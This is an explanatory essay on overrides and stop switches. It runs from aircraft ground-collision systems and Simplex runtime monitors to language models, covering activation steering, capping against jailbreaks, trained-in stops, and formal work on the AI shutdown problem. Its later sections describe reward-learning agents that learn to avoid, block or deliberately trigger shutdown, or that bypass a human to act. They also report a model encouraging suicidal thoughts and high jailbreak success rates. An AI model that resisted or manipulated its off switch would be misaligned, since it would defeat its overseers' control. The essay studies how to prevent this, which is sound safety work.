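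The Auto-GCAS test team at first let the pilot override the system at any time, according to *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, a page by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The team changed its mind after testing showed that even a slight push by the pilot in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below its minimum altitude. But a pilot with no override could not correct a false activation. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) counts the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm, along with avoiding injury to the pilot, preventing damage to the airframe and keeping the aircraft controllable.

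Accounts of the finished system differ on whether the pilot can override it. EAA's *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (2018) describes it as locking the pilot's controls until the aircraft is clear, while Lockheed Martin mentions a pilot override. The student who pulled harder during the recovery evidently had some control.

### The Simplex architecture

Nobody can guarantee what an F-16 pilot will do, but engineers can study a single recovery manoeuvre thoroughly. The same division of labour appears in the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, credits to Sha (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

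- a high-performance controller, which does the normal work but comes with no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller, which is simpler and can keep the system out of danger
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in control

Engineers first used Simplex to try out complex new controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous, and to update control software while it was running. Runtime assurance is the wider practice of keeping a system safe through checks and backups during operation.

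A situation is recoverable if the safe controller could take over now and keep the system out of danger from then on. At each check, the monitor considers everything the high-performance controller could do before the next check. If the situation would still be recoverable in every case, the high-performance controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the safe controller immediately. This guarantees that a system that starts in a recoverable situation stays in one while the high-performance controller is in charge, so whenever the monitor switches, the safe controller can still keep the system out of danger.

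This argument doesn't depend on the high-performance controller's code, which could contain a million branches or an undecidable loop. But every command that controller gives must go through the switch (coverage), and it must have no way to alter the switch or the safe controller (integrity).

The choice of backup controller determines how much freedom the main controller has. Suplisson points out that the F-16's single planned manoeuvre does not suit transport or bomber aircraft, which climb less well and may have to turn to avoid a mountain rather than fly over it. In simulations, a method that calculated the best escape each time could wait longer before taking over, or use gentler controls, than one that chose among five planned manoeuvres. A more capable backup leaves the pilot in control for longer, but it is also harder to verify.

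The backup should also differ in design from the program it replaces, because a copy would have the same faults. *GURU* notes that a major worry in nuclear plants is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

### How early the switch must act

A road vehicle is easier to work through than an F-16. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. After the monitor switches, the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act, and then they slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs is:

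```
delay:    20 × 0.5       = 10 m
braking:  20² / (2 × 5)  = 40 m
total:                     50 m
```

A monitor that switched at exactly 50 metres would be safe only if it checked continuously. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle can travel 2 metres between checks. It might be 50.1 metres away at one check and 48.1 at the next, when it is too late to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch whenever the distance is less than 52 metres.

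Even the 52-metre figure is correct only if the vehicle holds a steady speed until the brakes act. If the high-performance controller were accelerating the vehicle at 3 m/s² for the whole 0.6 seconds between the last check and the start of braking, the vehicle would cover about 12.5 metres, reach 21.8 m/s and need another 47.5 metres to stop, or about 60 metres in all. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the controller could give, unless something else limits those commands.

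The calculation also depends on the braking rate. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the vehicle at only 2.5 m/s², half the assumed rate. A vehicle that held its speed until it switched at 52 metres would then still be moving at about 14 m/s when it reached the obstacle, because the monitor, though working as designed, used the wrong braking rate.

Skoog prefers to measure margins in time, because the same distance gives less time at higher speeds. At 20 m/s, a vehicle that needs 50 metres to stop and has 60 has a margin of 10 metres, or half a second. At 40 m/s it needs 180 metres to stop, and a 10-metre margin lasts only a quarter of a second. In tests of Auto GCAS, an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude in 0.3 seconds, according to NLR.

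### Learned controllers

Simplex appeals to engineers who use neural networks because it does not require them to verify the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that neither testing nor verification before release can guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its developers anticipated. It therefore proposes a Simplex layer during operation. Testing would set the monitor's thresholds, and verification would establish the rules it enforces.

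*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes two adaptations of the design. The Neural Simplex Architecture pairs a neural network with a verified controller, and a distributed version extends the approach to groups of machines. In the distributed version, each machine has its own safeguard, but designers must also prove that the safeguards interact safely, since two vehicles that each swerve safely around an obstacle could hit each other.

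LeClair and colleagues report a flight test of a runtime assurance system developed by NASA, although no learned controller was in charge. A small aircraft with a commercially available autopilot made 53 flights, totalling 61.3 hours. The system kept the aircraft from hitting the ground in re-creations of real accidents and produced few unwanted activations. The test also exposed critical deficiencies in NASA's software. Simplex requires proof that the monitor and the backup are correct, rather than the complicated controller, but they can have faults too.

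The civilian design therefore limits the backup as well. The autopilot turns and climbs only at its normal rates, whatever the collision avoidance software requests, and the pilot can disconnect it. A faulty request can still lead to a crash if nobody reacts, as LeClair and colleagues acknowledge, but the controls will not suddenly swing to their limits.

Auto GCAS provides only partial evidence that a backup would work with a learned controller, because pilots also want to avoid the ground. They seldom come near the boundary where the system takes over, so it seldom has to act. A neural network trained to finish a course quickly might fly along that boundary the whole time. The backup would then take over far more often, and even a small error in the boundary could matter on every flight.

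### When a stop does harm

Auto GCAS climbs because an aircraft cannot simply stop in the air. Machines on the ground can stop, but the way they stop matters. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
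- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Some machines may be safer to stop with the power still on. A heavy grinding wheel can spin for a long time after the power is cut, while a powered motor can brake it. A robot arm may need power to hold up its load. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risks of the machine. Ending the greenhouse program during its wait resembled a category 0 stop and left the valve open, whereas a category 1 stop would close the valve before ending the program.

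Even a simple stop button can lead to harm, either because nobody presses it in an emergency or because someone presses it without cause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man whose shirt caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. But stopping an escalator suddenly can also injure the people on it.

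An automatic system can also choose the wrong way to stop. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to follow by pulling over out of traffic, so the car set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at about 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

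The pull-over manoeuvre was an override that replaced normal driving with a fixed response. It began promptly and had not been tampered with, but it did not produce a safe result. The safe response depended on what had happened in the collision, and the software got that wrong. Pulling over may well be safer than blocking a lane after a minor side impact, but with a person under the car it was the worst available choice. Staying put is not always right either, for example on a railway crossing.

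### An AI agent on a computer network

Auto GCAS can offer its guarantee because the physics of flight is well known, a climb away from the terrain is known to be safe, and the system can measure how close the aircraft is to the point of no return.

An engineer can often predict what one command will do, but nothing on a network corresponds to a vehicle's inertia. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s cannot be 100 metres away a tenth of a second later, whereas one command can start erasing a whole database, and Google's faulty policy spread around the world within seconds. Checking every tenth of a second is therefore not enough, and each action has to be checked before it happens, as a monitor built into the harness does.

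*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate of this kind for changes that AI agents make to cloud infrastructure. The gate can enforce the procedure for approving a change, but the judgement that the change is sound remains probabilistic. A developer can set a firm limit on a vehicle's distance from a wall, the money an agent spends or the number of servers it rents, because each of these can be measured. There is no similar measurement of how close a firewall change is to letting in an attacker.

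Only some tasks have a safe state. If the agent edits a copy of a database, the harness can throw the copy away. If the agent is halfway through moving records from one live database to another, stopping it may leave both incomplete, and restoring a backup would lose any legitimate changes made since. Nothing can recall an e-mail that someone has already read. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk AI systems "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely define one. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specified what a stop must preserve or when the system may start again.

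The agent also needs a simpler program that can take over. *GURU* has one because it works in fields such as spaceflight, where engineers already have validated programs for calculating orbits. Its AI agents do the high-performance work, the validated programs serve as backups, and a set of rules determines which to use. No comparable program can finish an arbitrary task that a user gives an AI agent.

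A developer can still supply all three ingredients by making the agent's job narrow enough. Suppose the agent only chooses how many servers a website uses, between 10 and 100, and engineers know that 60 can handle any load the site receives. A monitor can measure how busy the servers are and switch to a fixed 60 while there is still time to start the extra machines. If the agent can also run any command it writes on those servers, engineers can no longer list everything that might happen before the monitor's next check.

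## Overrides inside a language model

A developer might want to put an override inside the language model that writes an AI agent's commands, to keep it from writing harmful ones. She can read every weight and the program that runs the model, but adding a branch to that program doesn't help much, because its branches have almost nothing to do with what the model writes.

### The loop that produces the text

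In outline, the program looks like this:

```
1  text = prompt
2  repeat:
3      if stop_pressed(): exit
4      h = numbers_for(text)
5      for each layer:
6          h = relu(weights[layer] * h + offsets[layer])
7      token = pick_from(h)
8      text = text + token
9      if token == end_marker: exit
```

A token is a word or part of a word, and `h` holds the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. On line 6, each layer multiplies the activations by its weights, adds fixed offsets and replaces every negative result with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives this rule for a simple network. A language model's layers are more complicated, but their steps are the same for every prompt, except that in some models the activations determine which of the weights are used.

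The program therefore runs the same nine lines whether the user requests a soup recipe or a poison recipe. The answers differ because the numbers in `h` differ. The program's control flow graph has only a few blocks, and none of them runs only when the model writes about poison.

The check on line 3 works as well as block S did in the greenhouse. Once someone presses the switch, the model produces at most one more token, whatever it is writing about.

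The rule "never explain how to make a poison" has no such line. A check before line 8 would have to judge whether the text explains how to make a poison, which ordinary code cannot do reliably. A company can divert such requests with a separate classifier, but the classifier is usually another neural network, so its judgement also depends on weights.

### A network as a branching program

The function `relu` on line 6 does contain a branch, though:

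```
relu(x):
    if x > 0: return x
    else: return 0
```

The network applies this function to each unit separately. A unit is "on" if its input is positive and "off" otherwise. A network of such units is therefore a branching program, and the developer knows where every branch is, so the argument for adding a stop branch might apply to neural networks after all.

A very small network shows what these branches are like. It has one input, `x`, and two units:

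```
a = relu(x)
b = relu(-x)
output = a - b
```

If `x` is 3, unit `a` is on and unit `b` is off. If `x` is −3, they swap. If `x` is 0, both are off. No input turns both on. Once we know which units are on, the output is a linear formula with no branches. Each pattern of on and off units corresponds to one path through an ordinary program. Katz and colleagues give an example network of this size whose output always equals its input, though this is not obvious from its branches.

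A network with 300 units has up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. The Linux verifier reached its limit at 18 branches.

Even with a complete list of the patterns, the developer would not know where to put the exit. The greenhouse programmer wrote the test on line 2 to separate dry soil from moist soil, but the tests in a neural network come from training, and each one checks only whether a weighted sum is positive. Thousands of these tests may contribute to a poison recipe, and the same ones may contribute to the soup recipe. Many large language models also use smoother functions than `relu`, which have no clean division between on and off.

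### What verification tools can prove

Some tools can still prove facts about a network without going through every pattern. They check whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues proved that even simple versions of this problem are NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a forbidden case by running the network, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time. This obstacle is milder than the halting problem, because a program can always reach the right answer eventually.

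The tool Reluplex first ignores the on-off rule and solves the linear part of the problem. It then works out limits on the values each unit can have, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. If the limits show that a unit is always on or always off, Reluplex considers only that case. It tries both cases only for units that the limits don't settle.

Earlier tools could handle about 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks with 300 units each, from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network would always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away.

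Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest, proving the rule in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and offsets).

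Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the team that proposed the contest's image-classifying transformers had cut them to two or three layers because of this difficulty. Those transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, has roughly a million times as many.

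Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. For the 2026 contest, a researcher trained six image classifiers with a method that makes their robustness easier to prove. The winning tool still failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about them within 1,000 seconds each. The tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

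A faster tool would still need an exact rule to check. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* considers only rules that can be written as linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. "No change of less than 1/255 to any pixel changes the label" is such a rule, but nobody has a formula for whether a text explains how to make a poison.

One test in the contest comes closer to language, with networks that sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise medical questions. The designers took a sentence, generated many rewordings and used another model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all these lists, and the verification tool had to prove that the network gave the right class everywhere in the box. A rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, where the proof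 doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers.

### Changing the activations

Since the activations determine the answer, a developer can try changing them directly while the model runs. This is called activation steering. It relies on the finding that many traits of a model's output correspond roughly to directions in its activations.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the developer wants the model to answer more cautiously. She records the activations during a set of cautious answers and averages them, which gives (5, 6). The average for a set of reckless answers is (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so she divides by 5 to get a direction of length 1, **v** = (0.6, 0.8).

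The component of **h** along **v** measures how far the activations extend in that direction. It equals 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. This component is 7.8 for the cautious average and 2.8 for the reckless average.

She can use **v** in two ways. She can add a fixed amount of it every time, so that **h** becomes **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. Or she can set a floor, τ, and raise the component only when it is below the floor:

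**h** becomes **h** − **v** × min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0)

Here **h**·**v** is the component. This second method is called activation capping, even though this version sets a minimum. Replacing "min" with "max" gives a ceiling. With α = 5 and τ = 5, the two methods do this:

| Activations before | After adding 5**v** | After applying a floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), component 2 | (5, 5), component 7 | (3.8, 3.4), component 5 |
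| (5, 5), component 7 | (8, 9), component 12 | (5, 5), unchanged |

Adding **v** pushes the second answer far beyond the cautious average, although it was cautious already. Capping leaves it alone.

Capping can have side effects. Suppose the first activation in the example also tracks how technical an answer is. Capping raised it from 2 to 3.8, so the answer may become more technical as well as more cautious. This would not happen if the directions for the two traits were at right angles, but a developer cannot assume they are.

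Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, apply the same method to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how software can build one from a plain description of a trait by taking the difference in average activations between two groups of answers. A negative α suppresses the trait. A developer can also monitor the component along the vector without changing the activations.

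### Steering compared with a plain instruction

By 2024 researchers had steered models such as Llama 2 by adding directions, but had mostly compared a few methods on small sets of tasks. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *AxBench*, using two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They tried to make the model work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests.

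Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it expressed the concept, whether it addressed the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. The averages were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting (an instruction placed before the request) | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (further training on examples), three versions | 0.615 to 0.741 |
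| ReFT-r1, a direction learned through training | 0.543 |
| Difference in means, as in the example above | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that sparse autoencoders perform poorly at steering and claims that they can outperform simple baselines.

The difference in means detected concepts much better than it controlled them. Given one text that contained a concept and one that did not, it ranked the first higher about 94% of the time, slightly more often than prompting did. It may therefore be more useful for triggering an override than for acting as one.

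Stronger steering also made every method's answers less relevant to the request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined such side effects in more detail by testing 23 methods, again on Gemma 2, with measures that included knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. No activation steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. One of the strongest methods raised the concept grade by 1.30 points on the larger model, but worsened eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range.

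Side effects also tended to be larger when requests were not in English. With difference in means, the smaller model's responses lost 0.27 points of relevance in English and an average of 0.61 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening behaviour A could strengthen B even though strengthening B weakened A. Overlap between the steering directions can't explain this alone, because it is the same both ways. Later layers probably respond differently to the two changes. The side effects were largely predictable before steering, so a developer could at least screen for them.

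A method designed to act only when necessary can still act when it isn't. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.3 70B. One stayed within about 3 points of the original model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Another caused a large drop in the score when it steered towards honesty, because many harmless answers fell on the wrong side of its threshold and it steered those too.

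These results leave open whether steering makes a good override. Most of the tests by Wu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues measured how well a method could add a subject to an answer, but a safety override usually has to keep something out. The users in their main tests also did not try to undo the instruction. A user who wants a harmful answer may write a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, and a plain instruction may not withstand it.

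### Capping the assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested capping against jailbreaks. A chatbot normally plays one character, a helpful assistant, but can slip into others. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a demon, and recorded their activations. The assistant axis is the average activation for a model's normal character minus the average for the roles.

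Models could drift along this axis without any attack. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant while helping with code, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this.

For Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, the best version of the cap changes the program's inner loop roughly like this:

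```
for each layer:
    h = relu(weights[layer] * h + offsets[layer])
    if layer is one of 46 to 53:
        if component(h, v[layer]) < floor[layer]:
            raise the component to floor[layer]
```

Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and for Llama they capped 16 of the 80 layers. They set each floor at the 25th percentile of the components they had recorded across all the roles and the normal character. That percentile was close to the assistant's average, so the cap probably alters many ordinary answers slightly.

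They then tried 1,100 combinations of a jailbreak and a harmful question. Each jailbreak told the model to play a character likely to comply. Without the cap, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

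This is a much better result than one might expect from the comparisons with prompting, but a model that had answered 80% of the jailbreaks harmfully would still answer about 32% of them harmfully with the cap. Lu and colleagues used these tests to choose the layers and the floor, so the cap might do somewhat worse on new jailbreaks.

The cap is a real branch that every token passes through, and it guarantees that, apart from rounding errors, the component is at least the floor when the activations leave each capped layer. But the component is only loosely related to harm. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play an angel or a demon, its activations in the two roles were about equally far from the assistant's, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the roles, the correlation between the component and the rate of harmful answers was moderate, with an absolute value between 0.39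 and 0.52.

The right floor also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors set with English text for Qwen do not transfer to other languages. If the model's normal state in some language is below the English floor, the cap alters ordinary answers. If the normal state is far above the floor, the model can drift a long way before the cap takes effect.

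### Training a model to stop

A developer can also train an override into the weights. To make a model obey a stop instruction, she collects examples in which someone tells a model to stop and it does. Training then adjusts the weights until stopping is the most likely response to such an instruction.

Unlike the flag on line 3, a stop of this kind can take context into account. If a user asks the model to translate a sentence containing the word "stop", the model can carry on. If a user tells an agent to stop while it is moving records between two databases, the agent can finish the current record and report how far it got. This is similar to a controlled, category 1 stop on a machine.

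Whether the model stops depends on how its weights respond to the whole text, including parts that someone else may have written. Training a model to refuse harmful requests involves the same difficulty. Lu and colleagues asked the same three models harmful questions with and without a jailbreak, changing only the text around each question. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with a jailbreak, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without one.

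The developer can test a trained-in stop only on samples. Suppose she sends 10,000 stop instructions and the model obeys every one. By a standard calculation, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If users later send a million stop instructions, her tests are still consistent with up to about 300 failures. The calculation also assumes that the users' instructions resemble hers, which is unlikely if someone is trying to make the model ignore them. An agent may also have learned to pursue a task that stopping would interrupt, which could complicate testing.

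Capping has the same weakness. The developer can prove from the code that the component is never below the floor when it leaves a capped layer, but she can only estimate from samples how often a harmful answer gets through. She needs no estimate for the flag on line 3, because she can see from the graph that every path to a new token passes through it.

It therefore makes sense to combine a trained-in stop with the flag. The operator can tell the model to stop, give it a minute to tidy up and then set the flag whether or not it has finished. The operator's software, not the model, should time the minute. The flag does not help when nobody recognises an answer as harmful until it is complete, so developers still depend on training, steering and classifiers in those cases.

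All of this assumes that the developer is running the model. A copy of the weights includes a trained-in stop but not a cap, and whoever holds the copy can change the weights. Lu and colleagues could add caps to Qwen and Llama because the companies behind these models had published the weights. For the same reason, nobody can make everyone who runs those models keep a cap in place.

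## Agents that may have a reason to resist the switch

An AI agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid its off switch without being programmed to, because it misses out on rewards each time it is stopped. The failures at Knight, Google and Cloudflare did not test integrity because those programs had nothing to gain by staying on, whereas an agent that learns from rewards might. Since about 2015, researchers have looked for ways to design an agent with no reason to resist shutdown, and more recently others have tested how language models respond to it.

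### Learning from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to choose those that bring the most reward. They describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down quickly and carry it in. These shutdowns lower the average reward for going out, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

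To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- a rule that says when to interrupt, for example when an operator sends a signal or the robot reaches the edge of a cliff
- a probability, θ, that the interruption then takes effect
- a fixed behaviour that replaces the agent's own, such as stopping or stepping back from the cliff

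Each interruption takes effect only with probability θ, because an agent that people always interrupted in some situation might never learn what to do in it. θ has to rise towards 1 over time, but it can rise slowly. For one idealised agent, Orseau and Armstrong set θ at 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) after *t* steps. With natural logarithms, about 7% of interruptions would still have no effect after a million steps. An operator who needs a dependable stop during training would find that hard to accept.

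An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. A small example shows how an agent can fail this test. The agent can do a task that gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, or a better task that gives a reward of 1 at every step. But an operator may interrupt the better task from the second step on and force an action that gives no reward. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier.

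```
0.9 job:                          0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + ... = 1.8
better job, no interruptions:     1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...     = 2
better job, 50% chance of an
interruption at step 2 only:      1 + 0.25 + 0.5           = 1.75
```

An agent that takes the interruptions into account chooses the 0.9 job and so stays where the operator's switch is never used.

Whether an agent takes them into account depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimated values, one for each action in each situation. After every step they move an estimate towards a target:

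```
Q-learning:  reward + 0.5 * value of the best next action
Sarsa:       reward + 0.5 * value of the next action actually taken
Safe-Sarsa:  reward + 0.5 * value of the next action the agent
                            itself would have chosen
```

Suppose the agent takes the better job and the operator interrupts at the next step. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, which is 2, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without an interruption. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, which gives no reward at first and is worth 1, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If this happens half the time, the Sarsa estimate falls below 1.8 and the agent changes to the 0.9 job. Safe-Sarsa, a variant that Orseau and Armstrong designed, removes the bias by changing the next-action value in the Sarsa target.

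They proved these results for agents that face a limited number of situations and keep trying every action in each. They left open whether methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a table of values, can easily be made safe in the same way. Developers mostly use such methods to train language models with rewards.

The proofs also assume that the agent cannot tamper with the switch. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the interruption is part of the agent and applies after it has made its own choice, so no action can alter it. They show that a suitable agent learns no reason to avoid interruptions. A real agent that could disable the switch might still do so for an unrelated reason, such as freeing memory.

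### An agent that defers because it is unsure

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen the right rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their agent tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the agent off.

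Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human never errs, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The agent then does best by leaving the human in control of the switch.

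The result changes if the agent is more confident and the human makes mistakes:

| Chance that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

In the last row, the human wrongly blocks a good action 19% of the time and prevents a bad one only 4% of the time, so the agent does better by acting without asking. If the human errs 20% of the time, the agent defers only when the chance that the action is good is between about 33% and 89%. Below that range, it switches itself off.

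The main weakness of this approach is that the agent may be confident and wrong. People especially need to stop an agent that is 95% sure of something false, but such an agent assigns little value to asking them.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies the game with an agent that learns what people want from their choices. It proves that if people reason imperfectly, the agent can remain under their supervision only if it tracks its own uncertainty. A model that produces a single best guess does not do this.

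Benavoli and colleagues also found a problem with the way companies collect preferences to train language models. A person who compares two answers usually has to pick one, even if she cannot rank them. If she sees the same pair later, she may pick the other, and an agent that learns from her choices will treat the reversal as a mistake. By the arithmetic above, an agent that overestimates human error defers less often than it should. They would therefore allow for options that a person cannot rank.

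Even a person who reasons perfectly may lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues gave each side private information and showed that the agent may then avoid the switch although the human makes no errors of reasoning. Suppose an agent could delete some old files. Only the agent knows whether a backup exists, and only the user knows whether she still needs the files. All four combinations are equally likely, and deleting the files has these values:

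| | User doesn't need the files | User needs the files |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 10 | 4 |
| No backup | 10 | −20 |

If the agent asks, a user who needs the files will refuse, because there may be no backup. When a backup exists, asking is worth (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 on average, while deleting the files without asking is worth (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. The agent goes ahead, and the user benefits on average. But she cannot tell this agent from one that bypassed her because it had misjudged the situation. If the agent could report the backup, it would not need to bypass her, but she would be relying on the report being true.

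*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, shows that even if each agent would accept human correction when acting alone, a group of them can resist it when they respond strategically to one another.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Another approach, utility indifference, adds to the agent's score to make up for being stopped. Suppose an agent runs the greenhouse and its score is the value of the crop, which will be 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone presses the switch. If it can block the switch by giving up 1 point, it gains by doing so whenever the chance of a press is above 10%. If the designer adds 10 to the score after a press, the agent gets 10 whether or not someone presses the switch, but only 9 if it blocks the switch.

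In general, the compensation is the score the agent expects if nobody presses the switch, minus the score it expects if someone does:

```
expected total = P(press)    * (score if pressed + compensation)
               + P(no press) * score if not pressed
               = score if not pressed
```

The chance of a press no longer affects the agent's expected utility, so the agent gains nothing merely by changing that chance. Armstrong proposed such compensation in 2015 to cancel the bias from a single interruption, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to a wide class of agents.

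Soares and colleagues also identified serious faults. An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working. If a wire comes loose, repairing it lowers the agent's score by 0.1 and gains it nothing. The agent also has no reason to put a switch in any new agent it builds, or to preserve its own if it can rewrite its code.

A less obvious fault gives the agent a reason to get the switch pressed. Suppose there is a 50% chance of frost, and the crop will be worth 10 without frost and 2 with it. The agent's expected score is 6. If it can arrange for someone to press the switch whenever there is a frost, the switch will be left alone only when there is no frost, so the expected score without a press rises to 10. The compensation for a press rises too, so the agent expects 10 overall, even though frost is just as likely as before. Soares and colleagues considered other ways to calculate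 the compensation, but none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

### Thornley's theorems and proposed remedy

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that the difficulty is not limited to one formula. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise the argument, an agent that prefers the switch unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Here "prefers" refers only to what the agent would choose, not to any feelings.

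The greenhouse example shows why neutrality is fragile. Suppose the agent is indifferent between shutdown and a crop worth 10. To be useful, it must also prefer a more valuable crop to a less valuable one. If it expects a crop worth 11, it therefore prefers the crop to shutdown and has a reason to block the switch. If it expects 9, it prefers shutdown and has a reason to get someone to press the switch. Perez notes that patience can make the problem worse, because an agent that values distant rewards may give up more now to keep running.

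This reasoning assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Thornley's remedy is to train an agent that ranks outcomes only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It would prefer a crop of 11 to a crop of 10 at the end of the day, but would have no preference between either crop and a shutdown at noon. Suppose it has these options:

| | Crop if shutdown comes at noon | Crop if shutdown comes in the evening | Chance of shutdown at noon |
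|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Pay 1 to block the switch | 4 | 9 | 1% |

An ordinary agent averages across the columns. It expects 7.5 if it leaves the switch alone and 8.95 if it blocks the switch, so it blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Blocking is worse for both the noon and the evening shutdown, so this agent leaves the switch alone, whatever the chance of an early shutdown.

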